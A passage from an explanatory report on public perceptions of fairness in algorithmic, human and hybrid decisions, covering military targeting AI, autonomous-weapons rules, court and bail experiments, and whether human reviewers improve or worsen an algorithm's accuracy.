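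This looks milder than the opposition Ipsos found five years earlier, but the question was about defence, and the countries were different. Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who reject lethal autonomy on principle were no less favourable to military AI overall. They gave lower ratings mainly to the system that kills without a human. Most of this objection therefore seems not to apply to AI that proposes targets to a human.

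The US military already uses such AI on a large scale. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who wrote that the Grok model helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Many officers can work at once, so the pace does not show how closely anyone examined each target. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". In a September poll, only 8 percent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war.

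### What the US directive requires, and where the UN talks stand

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a human to approve each target. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding when, where and against what to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The Harpy could meet this standard if its commander understood what it would attack and limited where it flew. Most Americans in the ARI poll wanted a stricter rule.

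A Pentagon memo in January 2026 may have weakened even the existing rule. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against these weapons, says in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement. That wording leaves open whether the directive still applies in full.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Instead, a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules,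 which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The Harpy, which targets radar, would probably be restricted rather than banned.

According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a treaty that all the others support.

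## Does a human signature make the same decision acceptable?

In Pew's 2026 survey, about half of the Americans who would refuse a diagnosis from AI alone would accept one that a human had reviewed, but the survey did not specify how much work the reviewer does. Experimenters can vary that amount and see whether people's ratings change.

A simple ratio makes the results easier to compare. Suppose people rate a procedure's fairness at h when a human decides alone, at m when a machine does, and at s when a human signs off on the machine's recommendation. Then:

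share of the gap closed = (s − m) / (h − m)

A ratio of 0 means people find the machine's decision no fairer when a human is involved. A ratio of 1 means they find the hybrid procedure as fair as a human's own decision, and a ratio above 1 means they find it fairer. The ratio only makes sense if people rate the machine's decision as less fair than the human's, which they don't always do.

### A brief look from a judge

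The largest test is the 2026 court study by Chen and colleagues. In two experiments, 7,651 participants assessed decisions made by a human, an algorithm or a hybrid procedure. The decisions concerned sentencing, bail and arbitration, a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an outsider's ruling.

Participants again thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. The gap disappeared in the sample as a whole when a human reviewed the recommendation, even if the review was minimal. At a seminar in Hong Kong in March 2026, Chen and colleagues described the judge's two levels of review as "thorough" and "brief".

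A claim that no gap remains depends on whether the experiment could have detected one. If the participants were spread evenly over the five versions (the algorithm alone, and a thorough or a brief judge with or without an algorithm), each version had about 1,500 readers, enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation most of the time. The gap in the 2021 bail study was roughly four times that size, assuming a typical spread of answers. Chen and colleagues would probably have noticed if a brief review had left much of a gap like that.

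People may accept a brief review because they care mainly about who has the power to stop a wrong decision, and a judge has that power however quickly she reads. They may also assume that an experienced judge needs only a few minutes to spot a bad recommendation, in which case they don't see the review as a formality.

Participants may instead have found the description hard to use because each of them assessed only one version and couldn't compare a brief review with a thorough one. Bigman and Gray likewise found that people made little use of a success rate unless they could compare it with another. People who saw both reviews might well object to the brief one.

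The comparison between brief and thorough reviews also did not include a judge who signs without looking at the case. The warning about "human-washing" therefore goes one step beyond that comparison. The step is reasonable, because if the public barely distinguishes brief reviews from thorough ones, a court that shortens its reviews further may lose little public confidence as long as it can still call them reviews.

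### Why the effect was weaker among Black liberals

Chen and colleagues found that the hybrid procedure closed the gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Earlier accounts of the study describe the ethnic difference differently. In September 2025, when the study consisted of one experiment with over 4,800 observations, the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) reported in a seminar notice that the fairness gap persisted among Black participants but was significantly smaller than among White participants. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that Black participants thought the hybrid courts were less fair than White participants did.

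If the 2025 notice refers to the gap between a judge and an algorithm, all three statements can be true at once. In an invented example, White participants rate a judge 5, an algorithm 4, and a hybrid of the two 5, while Black liberals rate them 4.6, 4 and 4.3. Black liberals then have a smaller gap between judge and algorithm (0.6 points rather than 1), they rate the hybrid lower than White participants do, and the hybrid closes only half of their gap.

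Something about the algorithm seems to bother these participants even when a judge has the last word. Distrust of judges would not by itself explain a partly closed gap, because it would also lower the rating of a judge working alone. Participants may have heard that risk tools overstate the danger from Black defendants, as ProPublica reported of COMPAS, or they may expect judges to follow the tool rather than check it. The estimate for any one subgroup is less precise than the overall result, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But a court that relied on the average would overlook the difference, and Black Americans are over-represented among the people criminal courts sentence.

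### Four degrees of human involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, who also co-wrote the court study, had already tested a form of human involvement weaker than a brief review. For an experiment published in 2023, they recruited 1,598 participants in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about three public decisions: a police officer using predictions of violent crime in different areas of a city, a school board choosing applicants by their chances of graduating, and an immigration officer placing refugees where they are likely to find work. Participants did not learn how any case turned out.

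Each participant saw one of four divisions of labour between human and machine, and it was the same in all three stories. The averages below combine the three stories.

| Arrangement | What participants read | Fairness (1–7) | Expected accuracy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | A human analyses the case in depth and decides | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| High involvement | An algorithm makes an assessment, and the human always makes one too before deciding | 5.20 | 5.20 |
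| Low involvement | The human has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone, and only sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Machine alone | An algorithm decides, and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Low human involvement closed about 80 percent of the gap in perceived fairness between machine and human decisions. High involvement raised perceived fairness by more than twice that gap, so participants thought it fairer than a human working alone. These proportions are rough because the gap was only a quarter of a point, less than half of what the bail study found.

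The difference between low involvement and a human alone was 0.05 points and not statistically significant. If answers vary as much as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume in their calculations, the margin of error is about 0.2 points either way. People might therefore mind low involvement a little without the experiment detecting it. The evidence that low involvement is better than no human is somewhat stronger (p = 0.017 after adjusting for participants' characteristics and for each participant giving three ratings).

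Hermstrüwer and Langenbach examined whether beliefs about accuracy explained the ratings. These beliefs largely explained the ratings for high human involvement, since participants expected two assessments to be more accurate than one. They did not explain the ratings for the machine alone, which participants thought was about as accurate as a human but still rated less fair. Adjusting for expected accuracy hardly changed that difference. In the bail study, doubts about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap, though a general dislike of a procedure could distort the estimates in both studies.

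The adjustment changed the result for low involvement. Among people who expected the same accuracy, those who read about low involvement gave lower fairness ratings than those who read about a human deciding alone, although the difference falls just short of the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.067). Participants may have objected to an official who usually follows the machine, but excused it because they expected the machine to help her get the answer right. In that case, acceptance of low involvement could fall if the public came to think the algorithm was inaccurate.

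The sample was probably more favourable to AI than the country's population. Sixty-three percent were men and nearly four in five had a degree, and polls find both groups more favourable to AI. The average for every arrangement, even the machine alone, was above the midpoint of the scale. Participants' preferences were much the same whether the procedure would apply to them or to the public. This partly answers the complaint that people in these studies are only judging what happens to strangers, though participants were still only imagining that the procedure applied to them.

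Participants rated high human involvement 0.36 points fairer than low involvement, a larger difference than the one between a human and a machine. This seems to conflict with the court study, in which a brief review was as good as a thorough one.

The two studies differ, however, in what the human does. The official with low involvement leaves most cases entirely to the algorithm, whereas the judge in the court study briefly reviews a case. High involvement also guarantees a complete second analysis, which is a benefit in itself if two opinions are better than one. People may accept a brief review of every case and still mind when most cases get none, but they don't seem to mind much, since they rated low involvement almost as highly as a human alone.

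### How a human compares with accuracy and cost

In these experiments, participants could favour more human involvement without anyone having to pay for it. A real office has to pay its staff with money it could spend on better software. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) tested how much people value human involvement when a system's other features vary too. They asked UK residents to choose between systems for processing immigration visa and local parking permit applications. The journal received the first version of the article in June 2021, so respondents had not yet used today's chatbots.

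The method is a conjoint experiment, which describes each alternative by a list of features and sets each feature at random. One parking system might be accurate and expensive with little human involvement, and another cheap and error-prone with a great deal. Respondents choose the system they prefer. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of each one from the same set of choices. For human involvement, the effect is:

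P(chosen | more human involvement) − P(chosen | less human involvement)

Each probability is an average over all combinations of accuracy, cost and the other features. If people chose systems with more human involvement 55 percent of the time and systems with less 45 percent of the time, the effect would be ten percentage points. Respondents don't have to say how much human involvement matters to them. Someone who tells a pollster that it is essential may still give some of it up for a cheaper and more accurate system, and her choices will show this.

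Horvath and colleagues measured perceived procedural fairness and acceptance, meaning agreement that the use of AI is appropriate for the service. Both increased with high accuracy, lower cost, greater transparency and a system for appeals, and when the data was not shared and no private company was involved. Human involvement had a less consistent effect. It tended to raise acceptance but had less effect on perceived fairness, and in one of the three scenarios respondents preferred less human involvement.

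The effect of a feature depends on how widely researchers vary it, as in Longoni and colleagues' comparison of medical providers, so this ranking is not fixed.

The alternatives were also all hybrids of human and AI, so the experiment can show what people think of a larger human share of the work, but not whether they would accept having no human at all. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results suggest that a small human role is enough to satisfy most people. If so, enlarging that role should do little for fairness, which is roughly what Horvath and colleagues found.

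Respondents wanted less human input in the scenario where officials had substantial discretion over parking permits. When officials had little discretion over these permits, respondents preferred more human involvement, as they did for visas. Perhaps they thought that a parking permit should depend on a few simple facts, and that an official with discretion could favour her friends. This would be consistent with Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, in which participants disliked decisions that mixed principles.

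People might welcome discretion more in visa decisions, since an applicant may have circumstances that no form covers. But the experiment used only one version of the visa scenario, so it doesn't show how people would react if the officials had more or less discretion. Respondents' views on human involvement in visa decisions also varied with how readily they adopted new technology, one of the few individual differences that mattered.

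### Can a human make up for a bad machine?

Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's faults. To test this for accuracy, they would compare how much inaccuracy puts people off when the human does little with how much it does so when the human does more:

(loss of support from inaccuracy, little human involvement) − (loss of support from inaccuracy, more human involvement)

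A positive result would mean that the human partly makes up for the machine's errors. The experiment produced little evidence that a human makes up for inaccuracy, high cost or the other unattractive features. A difference between two differences has about twice the margin of error of a single feature's effect, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

This finding suggests that human-washing is less of a danger when people know about a system's faults. Respondents who could see that a system was inaccurate rated it lower, and a larger human role did little to change that. Chen and colleagues are worried about faults that the public cannot see. A defendant who does not know how often the algorithm is wrong has no error rate to weigh against the reassurance of a judge's name on the order. Publishing error rates would make it harder for an institution to use human reviewers to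 make a faulty system seem acceptable.

### When the human makes no difference

Some experiments find that adding human oversight to an algorithm has no detectable effect on perceived fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes one in which people thought the procedure was fairer when decisions could be contested, but not when a human oversaw them.

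This null result differs from the finding that people rate a hybrid procedure the same as a human's own decision, which favours the signature. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a 2018 study by Simmons in which 600 participants thought bail decisions equally fair whether or not the judge used a computer program. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI judges as significantly less fair, both in how they reached decisions and in how they treated people, but viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones. The court study also favours the signature.

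*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes a 2020 study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, though still less fair than purely human ones. The 2024 study of medical advice also found lower ratings for a human working with AI than for a physician alone.

One reason oversight might not help is that people may already consider the algorithm as fair as a human. The 2021 review includes studies in which they did, and one about university admissions in which they thought the algorithm fairer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite a 2021 study by Nagtegaal, in which public employees found humans fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithms fairer for simple ones. Adding a human to a simple task might then make the procedure seem less fair. An experiment on oversight therefore needs a version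 in which a human decides alone. Without it, researchers who find that oversight made no difference can't tell whether it failed to help or whether people already thought the algorithm was as fair as a human.

### Authority may matter more than effort

The studies also differ in how much power the human has. In both the court study and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, the human had the final say even when she did little work, and people rated these procedures about as highly as a human alone. Newman and colleagues' participants were not reassured by staff who could adjust the bonuses an algorithm set by no more than 10 percent. A reviewer who adjusts every bonus by a few percent may work harder than a judge who glances at a file, but she cannot overturn a badly wrong result.

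These results suggest that people care more about whether the human could reject the machine's answer than about how closely she examines it. This explanation is tentative because it compares different experiments about different decisions. A direct test would describe the same bail decision to everyone and independently vary the judge's power to overrule the algorithm and the time she spends on the case. If authority matters more, people should find the decision more acceptable from a judge who has full power but spends one minute than from a judge who spends an hour but can only change the amount of bail.

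Mentioning "human oversight" might sometimes do little to make a decision more acceptable because the phrase is vague. It could describe someone who can reverse a decision or someone who watches the system and writes reports. A participant who imagines the second has little reason to think that a particular applicant will be treated more fairly. The description "A judge reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision" is much clearer about the person's role.

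The effect of a decision's stakes is harder to assess. Respondents wanted more human involvement for visas than for parking permits with wide discretion, but they also wanted more for parking permits with little discretion, where the stakes are just as low. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a similar pattern of ratings across policing, schools and refugees, except that participants rated policing procedures lower overall, especially human decisions. A human signature may therefore do less to make a decision acceptable where people distrust the officials who would sign, even if the decision is serious.

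None of these results isolates the effect of how visible the human is. A defendant can see and address a judge in a courtroom, while a visa applicant may know the official only as a name at the bottom of a letter. A visible reviewer should make a decision more acceptable than an unseen one who does the same work if people want a human to acknowledge them, but not if they want someone who can stop a mistake.

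These experiments also differ from real decisions because participants read how much of the work the human did, which the people subject to a decision seldom know. Smith would see a judge's signature on the order and would probably assume that she had read his file.

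## Can a hearing, reasons or an appeal replace the human?

A court that lets an algorithm decide bail could still let a defendant speak first, explain a refusal, or allow an appeal. People value these safeguards when a judge decides. If they also value them when a machine decides, an institution might win acceptance for automated decisions without employing a person to sign off on them.

### A hearing before a computer

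Chen and colleagues tested this in the two experiments behind the bail story. In the first, run in September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one of 24 stories. The stories varied in which of three disputes they described, whether a human or an algorithm decided it, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable (a 3×2×2×2 design).

Besides the bail case, Smith appeared in two other cases. In one, he went to private arbitration to seek a refund for a $2,500 camera that he believed had a smudge on the lens. In the other, he faced 5 to 15 years in prison for manslaughter because a bank teller had died of a heart attack after he waved a gun at her during a robbery. He lost all three cases and got the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

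In the versions with a hearing, participants read that Smith's testimony allowed the decision-maker to assess his credibility and emotions. When the decision-maker was an algorithm, it received the testimony as a transcript. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor counted and how different facts would have changed the result. The reasoning behind an uninterpretable decision was too complex to describe in simple terms.

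Participants rated an algorithm 0.466 points lower than a human on a fairness scale from 1 to 7. A hearing raised the rating by 0.297 points, and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.305. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 points for a refund decision, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, but the variation among these three gaps could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues found no evidence that the gap grows with the stakes, though their study was too small to rule out a sentencing gap half a point wider than the refund gap.

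The larger second study, in 2021, used only the bail case and found similar results. Using an algorithm lowered the score by 0.578 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.287 and an interpretable decision by 0.295. In both studies, roughly a fifth of participants later misremembered whether Smith had had a hearing, so a hearing that everyone noticed might have had a larger effect.

### Does the algorithm catch up with the judge?

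Suppose the effects in the first study simply add up. The expected fairness rating is then:

fairness = b − 0.466A + 0.297H + 0.305I

Here b is the rating of a human who holds no hearing and whose decision is not interpretable. A is 1 if an algorithm decides, H is 1 if there is a hearing, and I is 1 if the decision is interpretable. Otherwise A, H and I are 0.

Chen and colleagues call the use of safeguards to make up for the algorithm's disadvantage "algorithmic offsetting". An algorithm with both safeguards gains 0.602 points from them and loses 0.466 for not being human, so it ends up 0.136 above a human with neither. That lead has a margin of error of about a third of a point, so it is safer to call the result a tie. A human with both safeguards is still 0.466 ahead of the algorithm with both.

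The sum holds only if a hearing is worth as much before an algorithm as before a human, and the first study gave some reason to doubt this. A hearing added 0.47 points for a human but only 0.13 for an algorithm (p = 0.08). Interpretability added less for a human (0.19) than for an algorithm (0.43; p = 0.21). Chen and colleagues designed the second study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a similar difference in the value of a hearing. It found smaller differences, neither statistically significant. A hearing added 0.36 points for the judge and 0.23 for the algorithm, and interpretability added 0.34 and 0.26.

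The table repeats the calculation with these separate effects, using the published regression coefficients. A positive number means that the algorithm is ahead.

| Comparison | 2020, same effects for both | 2020, separate effects | 2021, same effects for both | 2021, separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm with both safeguards, human with neither | +0.14 | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Algorithm with both safeguards, human with both | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.58 | −0.69 |

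Allowing for separate effects hardly changes the comparison with a human who offers neither safeguard. It slightly widens the human's lead when the human and the machine each offer both safeguards, though this could be due to chance. Neither study suggests that the safeguards shrink the gap when judges provide them too.

The calculation also assumes that a hearing has the same effect whether or not the decision is interpretable. Chen and colleagues report no test of this assumption. But in the second study they directly compared an algorithm with both safeguards to a judge with neither and found no significant difference, which matches the calculation.

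### Which judge would the machine replace?

Chen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who wrote that AI judges need only be "at least as fair as human judges". Whether they meet that standard depends on which human judges he means. If people now get a decision on paper from an official who never hears them and whose reasoning they cannot follow, the first row of the table applies, and a machine that offers a hearing and reasons they can follow would seem about as fair. Chen and colleagues think this could be a realistic choice, because a human hearing in every case would be prohibitively expensive, while a machine might provide hearings cheaply. A machine might also decide disputes that would otherwise never reach a public court.

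The second row applies if defendants already get a hearing before a judge whose reasoning they can follow. Replacing the judge would leave them with the same safeguards, but people would rate the procedure about half a point less fair. In such a court, having a judge review the decision helps more, since even a brief review closed the overall fairness gap in the study by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026).

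The first row also compares a machine with a hearing to a human without one, so more money is spent on the machine. A government that can afford hearings for algorithmic decisions could instead spend that money on more time for its judges. A tie in that row therefore suggests that people would tolerate the machine, but it does not show that they are indifferent to who decides.

Interpretability also has a drawback, because people can exploit rules they understand. Chen and colleagues imagine a reckless driver who paints her red car black after learning that the algorithm fines flashy cars more heavily. The danger is greatest when an algorithm relies on indirect signs, such as a car's colour, rather than on what the law regulates, such as the car's speed.

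### Why being heard explains so little of the gap

The exploratory mediation analysis in the second study suggests that voice explains little of people's preference for a judge. Chen and colleagues found that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker considered all relevant facts accounted for 27 percent, whether it understood Smith's perspective for 12 percent, and whether Smith felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments for only 2 percent.

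This fits the finding that a hearing raises fairness ratings. People may value Smith's chance to speak, but it does not distinguish the human from the algorithm if he can speak before either. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap could close or even reverse where algorithms can be shown to decide more accurately.

The "hard" factors (accuracy and thoroughness) overlap with the "soft" ones (understanding and voice). A participant who thinks an algorithm would overlook what jail means for Smith's family might say that it fails to consider all relevant facts. That answer would count as a doubt about thoroughness, but it is close to the fear of being reduced to a number that Newman and colleagues studied. Participants also had to guess how Smith felt about his opportunity to speak, so the voice question may be a poor measure of whether they thought anyone had listened to him.

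### Reasons addressed to the person

The flowchart made the decision understandable, but nobody in the story gave Smith a reason. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested what happens when an authority gives one. They showed 4,250 German adults letters about three applications. An asylum seeker wanted to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate applied for a master's programme in psychology. Each letter either carried an official's signature or was unsigned and stated that the decision was fully automated.

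There were five kinds of letter. In the daycare case, the shortest told the mother only that she would not get a place. Another added that the authority had followed the regulations, without explaining the decision. A third gave the general rule for allocating places. The last two gave this rule and a reason specific to her, either causal (the centres she had chosen were full) or counterfactual (she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away).

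Each participant read the same kind of letter in all three cases. The table gives the effects on a seven-point scale that averages ratings of how fair the outcome was and how fairly the applicant was treated. The figures come from a regression that adjusts for participants' characteristics.

| What the letter adds to the decision | Gain for a human decision | Gain for an automated decision | Remaining gap |
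|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | 0.58 |
| A reference to the regulations | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| The general rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| The rule and a counterfactual reason | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| The rule and a causal reason | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

Individual reasons therefore raise both ratings, and they narrow the gap because they raise the machine's rating more. An automated decision with a causal reason scores about 0.6 points higher than an official's decision without any reason, and only 0.2 points lower than an official's decision with the same reason. This is a better result for the machine than Chen and colleagues' safeguards achieved. Perhaps a specific reason reassures the many people who doubt that the machine has taken account of the applicant's circumstances. But the studies also differ in country and in what was at stake, since the decisions in the German letters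 could not send anyone to jail.

The gap closed more in some cases than in others. With individual reasons, it was under 0.1 points for the master's programme and about 0.2 for the asylum seeker, and neither gap was statistically significant. For daycare it was still 0.26 with a causal reason and 0.36 with a counterfactual one. Daycare was also the only case where the causal reason did better than the counterfactual one, perhaps because telling a mother that she should have looked further afield sounds like blaming her.

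Counterfactual reasons are often the only kind available for complex machine learning systems. These systems find correlations in data, and their designers may be unable to say which facts caused a result. But the designers can change the inputs until the output changes, then report what made the difference. Several different changes may work, so someone has to choose which to report. Henning and Langenbach avoided this problem by writing the reasons themselves, for decisions with simple criteria. Their results show how people respond to a good explanation, but a real system may not be able to provide one.

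Even an empty reference to regulations made decisions seem fairer. In the university case, it raised perceived fairness as much as an individual reason did when an official decided, but less when the decision was automated. People may give an official who claims to have followed the rules the benefit of the doubt, but want more evidence from a machine. German administrative law takes the opposite approach by allowing exceptions to the duty to give reasons when an authority decides automatically.

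### The chance to challenge a decision

An appeal comes after the decision, so it can correct a mistake that neither a hearing nor a flowchart prevented. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) compared appeals, explanations and human oversight in one experiment. Their 267 participants read that a bank's algorithm had rejected Kim's application for a loan to pay for a house or a holiday.

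Some participants read an explanation of how much each fact counted and what would have got the loan approved. Some read that a bank employee checked decisions when the algorithm was not confident. Kim, the applicant, either could not appeal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask an uninvolved person to decide again on the same information.

Explanations improved ratings of how well the bank had informed Kim, and the right to appeal improved ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on the latter. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight made no difference than if it made one. This supports the idea that people care about the power to reverse a decision, because Kim could not know whether anyone had looked at her case. The result is less informative about a judge who reviews every recommendation.

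Participants rated the procedure about equally fair whether the appeal went back to the same system or to a new person. Where the bank had no human oversight, an appeal to the same system meant a machine reviewed its own decision. This suggests that an appeal can seem fair without involving a human. However, only about 90 participants read about each kind of appeal, and the procedure with an appeal to a person scored higher on a separate question about whether it met ethical standards.

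Part of the benefit of appeals comes from how Yurrita and colleagues measured fairness. One of the seven questions about the procedure was whether the decision could be corrected, and appeals had by far their largest effect on answers to that question. Appeals did less to convince participants that Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated her opportunity to express her views at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when she could object and send new information, and −0.65 when she could ask for a new decision-maker. Ratings of her influence over the outcome also stayed below zero.

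When Yurrita and colleagues asked what would have made the process fairer, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement, whether or not an employee already checked some decisions. Many wanted the person in the scenario to be able to discuss her case with someone. Others valued a quick answer, which more human involvement would delay. Because no version of the experiment had a human make the original decision, it cannot show how much an appeal would close the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions. In an earlier experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues tested several appeal designs, and none made an algorithm's decisions seem fairer.

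### Real participation, or only the feeling of it?

A hearing gives Smith a real part in the decision only if what he says can change it. If he tells the computer that the marijuana belonged to a passenger who has since confessed, a system that ignores this has not really heard him. Chen and colleagues' experiments cannot distinguish a real hearing from a sham one, because participants read that the algorithm considered Smith's words, and he lost whether or not he spoke.

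People's impressions are also a poor guide. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people treated computers much like other people, for instance by rating a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating. Someone could therefore feel heard by a machine that understood nothing. Similarly, the letters that merely mentioned regulations made decisions seem fairer without giving anyone a reason.

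Reading about a hearing may also be more reassuring than having one. Chen and colleagues mention a 2002 study by Avery and Quiñones, who found that when speaking up was unlikely to affect the result, people who did so thought the procedure less fair. A defendant who pleads with a machine and suspects it makes no difference might end up angrier than one who never got to plead.

An auditor can check whether a hearing influenced a machine's decision more easily than a judge's, because a judge can't forget what she heard and decide again. The auditor can run Smith's case through the machine again without his testimony, or with one important fact changed, and see whether the result changes. She can also add irrelevant sentences, which should make no difference. In a 2017 test that Chen and colleagues describe, ungrammatical distractions of this kind cut the accuracy of some reading systems from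 over 75 percent to 7 percent. Today's language models read far better, but a court would still need to test the one it used.

Such a test can show that Smith's words have a sensible effect, but not that anyone has recognised him as a member of the community with a point of view. Lind and Tyler thought the desire for this recognition is why people want to speak even when they expect to lose.

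## Does the retained human improve decisions or only their acceptance?

Even a brief review by a judge makes an algorithm's recommendations more acceptable. It may or may not make decisions more accurate, because the judge can correct the algorithm's errors but can also overrule it when it is right.

### When a second look creates more errors than it fixes

Let e be the machine's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. If the machine decides alone, the error rate is e. If she reviews its decisions, the error rate becomes:

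e·(1 − h) + f·(1 − e)

The left-hand term is the machine's errors that she misses, and the right-hand term is the errors she creates. The total is lower than e only if:

h·e > f·(1 − e)

She has to fix more errors than she creates, which means that more than half of her overrides must be right.

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 5 percent of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of the errors fixes 20 of the 50. If she also overrides 3 percent of the 950 correct decisions, she creates 28.5 new errors on average, and the total number of errors rises from 50 to 58.5. She would break even if she overrode about 2.1 percent of the correct decisions (0.40 × 0.05 / 0.95).

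This reviewer is quite good at telling right decisions from wrong ones, since she is 13 times as likely to override a wrong one. But the machine is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so she has far more chances to spoil a decision than to fix one. A more accurate machine is even harder to improve on. If it got only 1 percent of cases wrong, the same reviewer would fix 4 errors and create almost 30.

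The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If the machine's errors jail harmless defendants and the reviewer's errors release people who then miss a court date, fixing 20 errors may well be worth creating 28.5. In this example, review reduces total harm if an error she fixes does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as one she creates.

The calculation also assumes that rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one. This is true of a yes-or-no decision such as bail, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

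### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. In over 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

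People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One study in the collection found both patterns with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so for every 1,000 reviews they introduced 40 more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which means they corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at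 a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

Institutions that adopt a machine because it outperforms their staff are in the situation where human review did the most harm in the experiments. They can still expect better decisions than their staff made without the machine.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some of the numbers may be wrong. But the pattern matches that of the 2024 analysis, which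 used almost entirely different studies.

People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task, which suggests that checking a machine's finished decision may be a poor use of a human. However, this finding comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or court.

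Medical trials often don't compare humans using AI with AI alone. Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening included more than 100,000 women. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists with AI support found 29 percent more cancers than the usual pairs of radiologists without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings. This is strong evidence for giving radiologists AI, but the trial can't show what the radiologists added to the AI because it had no group whose scans AI read alone.

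### Judges who override a bail algorithm

The participants in Vaccaro and colleagues' collections ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and experienced officials might do better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases. Their decisions can be judged against a fairly clear legal standard, which was to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

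Judges' mistakes are still hard to count, because no one can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. To get around this, Angelova and colleagues relied on cases having reached the judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would detain, and the behaviour of those people helps to estimate what the detained defendants would have done. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely because she released more people.

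The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70 percent would have done better to decide their overrides by flipping a coin. But the remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

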